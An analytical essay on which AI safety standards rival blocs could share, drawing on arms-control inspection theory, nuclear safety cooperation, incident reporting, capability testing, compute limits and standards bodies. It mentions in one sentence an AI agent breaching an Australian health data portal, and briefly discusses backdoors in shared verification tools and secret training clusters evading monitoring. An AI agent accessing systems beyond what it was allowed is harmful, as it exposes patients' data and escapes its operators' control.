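Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The G20 includes members of both coalitions, so it would be a natural place for a wider agreement on AI, but the United States, as host, has shown little interest in one. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the United States had cut back the agenda and, according to its sources, saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders. AsiaOne expects them to deal with the tariff cuts and the truce there. They could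 also put Bessent's sentence about human involvement into a joint statement, which would turn an American claim into a commitment by both governments.

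## Which safety standards rivals can share

Rival blocs are likely to obstruct some safety standards far more than others, depending largely on what a government must reveal and whose secrets it would be revealing. Trump and Xi could put a sentence about human control of military AI into a joint statement without either having to let foreign officials into a command centre. A limit on training large models would demand much more, since each side would want to know how the other was using its chips.

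### Enough inspection, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though an agreement could save both sides money. They consider the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

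A deal can therefore work only if inspectors catch cheating often enough to deter it, but learn so little else that their side would rather keep the deal than exploit what they have learned.

Suppose a state that arms in secret has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period. If it has not yet succeeded, inspectors detect the attempt with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the model implies that the state will comply when

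[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*,

where *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is what the new weapons would be worth compared with the state's position if the deal collapsed, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. If λ is 20 percent, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 2, inspectors must detect at least 50 percent of attempts. If *G* rises to 50, they must detect 75 percent.

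Now suppose the inspected state could not safely allow inspections with a detection rate above 60 percent. A deal is then possible in the first case, at any rate from 50 to 60 percent, but not in the second.

Weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products need closer inspection, and inspections are riskier when other secrets are nearby. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide from spies. They reached no such agreement on air forces, because factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers.

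Britain resisted inspections partly because they would show how low its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials worried about Germany seeing it, but Britain's partnership with France gave them another reason to keep inspectors out. Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty to help defend France, and it did not want the French to see how little that promise was worth.

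Better inspection methods can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits to its own factories. INF Treaty negotiators later settled on narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

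The INF case also shows a problem with the theory. Soviet leaders became more willing to accept inspectors partly because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than vital secrets. But wanting a deal may itself lead leaders to judge inspection less dangerous, so it is hard to know how much that judgement caused the agreement.

### Four risks of working with a rival

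Inspection is only one way for a rival to learn something useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of joint safety work:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
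- It could give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They compare these risks across four areas of work.

| Area | Example | A main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Hardware secrets, or a backdoor that lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may steer the text to suit their own companies |
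| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could use it to build more capable AI |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's hacking skills | Methods that bring out a model's full abilities can also help improve it |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification research and protocols better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The researchers based these judgements on reasoning and examples and did not measure the risks. They also did not compare the benefits, and an area could be safe for rivals because work in it changes very little.

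Designing a measuring device together is much easier than letting the other side install one in a secret facility, so rivals could cooperate on verification research even though Coe and Vaynman blame verification for so many failed talks. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Their work helped bring into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which the two governments did not ratify until 1990. AI researchers could similarly test a chip-monitoring device on spare hardware in a third country. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws, to make it more likely that someone finds any hidden backdoor.

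### Why simple locks were easier to share

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off by mistake or on a rogue officer's orders, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away how a warhead worked.

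Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American efforts to cooperate with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, including efforts that failed. According to Hatz's summary, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A government can describe a simple lock in a document, but a more complex safety system requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, and each side risks exposing sensitive information.

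After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years on securing nuclear material. American and Chinese laboratories began similar exchanges in the 1990s, but these stopped after a US congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs, even though nuclear material still needed to be secured.

The same difference exists in AI. A company can explain in a few pages that two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights. But explaining how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests could reveal a lot about how it trains models in general.

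RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Washington may do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting instead. It also concludes from the nuclear case that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. These two points are in tension, because officials who discuss only reporting forms will not build the working relationships that engineers would need for more complex cooperation.

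### A shared incident form

Bucknall and colleagues think a common definition of an AI incident could help countries connect their own monitoring systems. Governments would also have to agree on the threshold for reporting, what information to share and who should receive it. An incident form could ask what kind of system was involved, what it did, whom it harmed and whether it was still running.

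This is an easy standard in Coe and Vaynman's terms. A government that hides an incident mostly avoids embarrassment and gains little military advantage, so *G* is small and the other side needs less inspection. Some incidents also leave evidence in the victim's network, though it can go unnoticed, as it did in Australia until OpenAI reported that its agent had breached the health data portal.

The form could still reveal too much. A hospital needs to know how an agent got in to repair the flaw, but another government doesn't need those details while other hospitals remain exposed. The company could send a full report to the victim and a shorter one through the US-Chinese incident channel.

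A partner might still object to sharing details of an incident on its own networks. Australia, for instance, might not want Washington to tell Beijing about a weakness in an Australian portal. A rule requiring the victim's government to approve any details shared would address this without giving every member of Pax Silica a say.

### A common test for dangerous capabilities

Tests are harder to share because the questions may be dangerous. To test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps are difficult and what a useful answer looks like. A rival could also use the test to measure its progress towards building a model with that capability.

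Testers also need techniques that bring out everything a model can do. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built the idea into some of their products. If an American institute found an equally effective technique today, sharing it with a Chinese institute could also make Chinese models better at ordinary work.

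Keeping test questions secret also protects the test, because a model trained on the questions can score well without being safer. Each country would therefore want to keep its own questions private, but the other would then have to trust results it could not reproduce.

Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in tests for false or biased content, in the software that runs tests, and in research on how reliable tests are. The United Kingdom and Singapore have each developed testing software that the network of AI safety institutes used in a joint exercise. American and Chinese testers could begin by running harmless questions on a model with public weights, such as Kimi K3. Both could download the same copy, so neither would need access to a company's private systems. Any difference in their scores would then come from how they tested.

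Blocs matter more for a joint test than for an incident form, because some of the methods American testers would bring may belong partly to their partners in the network of institutes. A government that shared sensitive methods with its allies might stop doing so if it expected Washington to pass them to Beijing. Washington and Beijing could largely avoid this by agreeing on which dangers to test for and what a report should contain, without sharing their sensitive test questions with each other.

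### A verified limit on training

It is very hard for a limit on training to meet both conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) details how the United States and China could lead an agreement on such a limit. The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². The paper estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the proposed maximum.

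Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The limit is so low because larger clusters could reach 10²⁴ operations quickly. If an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly four years to get there. A secret cluster of 1,000 could do it in roughly 23 days, so inspectors would have to find it within weeks.

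Such a cluster could fit in an ordinary building and look like any other small data centre. AI training is therefore much more like the aircraft factories of the 1930s than like battleships. A higher limit would be easier to check, because breaking it would take more chips and electricity, but it would also allow more powerful models.

Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. They accept that this could leak sensitive information, because the same building might hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and work for an intelligence agency. They hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually show whether the chips are training a model or only running one, much the same job as the missile sensor did in the INF Treaty. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how computing hardware is used are still at an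 early stage.

The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which inspectors cannot detect by counting chips. Scher and colleagues propose using interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this part, but both could expose research unrelated to the ban.

The blocs would matter a great deal here because Washington would need help from partners that make chips or host American data centres. Those partners would have to track new chips or admit inspectors, which could expose their companies' secrets to China. The nuclear export guidelines of the 1970s did not raise this problem because they did not cover the suppliers' own weapons.

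### Standards bodies that include both sides

Governments can build on existing international work on definitions and procedures. In 2017 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created a joint committee on AI standards. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and China's national standards body is a participating member. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018.

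Each country has one vote, and neither the United States nor China has a veto. A draft standard needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 countries voted, a bloc could stop a draft with eight votes.

The committee developed ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and check that its controls work. It does not set a level of danger at which a model becomes too risky to release. American and Chinese companies can therefore both meet the standard while making very different decisions about the same model.

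Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use standards bodies to promote their own interests. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Chinese participants were largely responsible for pushing some standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the trade rules then helped Chinese actors impose those standards on foreign companies in China. But Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

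Having many standards can also be a problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Google's philanthropic arm, describes AI governance as "increasingly fragmented and convoluted". It cites data sets of more than 1,400 international AI-related standards and more than 200 American state and federal laws and regulations. Companies are unsure which ones to follow, and regulators have to choose between copying an existing rule and adding another.

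Much of this divergence is unrelated to blocs. Colorado and California have taken different approaches to AI law, and 13 American states had issued executive orders on AI by January 2025 without agreeing on a definition of it. Faveri and colleagues want "regulatory interoperability", in which countries deliberately make their rules overlap, for instance by referring to the same standard. This could make trade easier, but it would not settle how much danger a government should accept.

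### Similar documents, separate laboratories

Researchers disagree about whether the world is splitting over AI, partly because they measure different things. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports on a Cambridge project that examined policy documents from international bodies and found their aims converging. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examined scientific papers and found American and Chinese research drifting apart.

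| | Turbov | Gallo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,041 documents from nine international bodies, spanning a decade | 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, and 1,239,696 other papers that cite them |
| Method | Compares the bodies' priorities and the means they propose | Compares joint papers and citations between countries with a random model |
| Finding | Similar aims, different means | The United States and China form two poles |
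| Main gap | National governments' own policies, and what companies do | Safety standards, and AI papers published after 2021 |

The bodies in Turbov's analysis include the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. Turbov found that they share priorities such as accountability, data protection and help for workers, despite having expected them to split along geopolitical lines. They differ over how to achieve these priorities. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials to approve a system before use, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turbov calls such approaches functionally equivalent, because each lets people examine, contest and correct AI decisions.

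That claim goes further than the evidence. An official can approve a system without telling the people it affects, and a person who knows that a bank used AI may still have no way to appeal. Turbov's article also does not explain how the team decided that two documents had the same aim. Many of these bodies work by consensus, so their texts tend to leave out whatever members could not agree on, which makes agreement look wider than it is.

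Gallo and colleagues compared how much two countries' researchers worked together with what each country's overall numbers of joint papers and foreign partners would predict. Between 2000 and 2021, American and Chinese researchers wrote more papers together but fell further below the prediction. This would happen if, for example, the actual number of joint papers rose from 100 to 500 while the predicted number rose from 120 to 900. Bucknall and colleagues can therefore also be right that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries.

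The result held when Gallo and colleagues used two other random models. Its link to geopolitics is less certain, because the EU's largest research countries (the study includes the United Kingdom) also drifted apart, though they do not belong to rival blocs. Large research communities may need one another less as they grow.

The pattern does not match membership of today's coalitions either. Research in India, Singapore and South Korea moved towards China and away from the United States, yet all three later signed the San Francisco Declaration. Research in Japan and Israel, which also signed it, moved closer to both powers.

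Diplomats can copy a definition from another organisation's document even if their countries' scientists never meet, so the documents can become more similar while research communities grow apart. But the people who carry out a shared text still have to make many decisions, and small differences in method can change the result of a safety test.

Suppose two countries both require developers to hold back any model with more than a 20 percent chance of completing a certain cyberattack. One model succeeds in 5 percent of attempts. Testers in one country measure the chance of success on a single attempt, so the model passes. Testers in the other let it try ten times, which gives it about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so it fails. Both countries have applied the rule honestly. Testers who had worked together would probably have noticed the ambiguity early and written the number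 of attempts into the standard.
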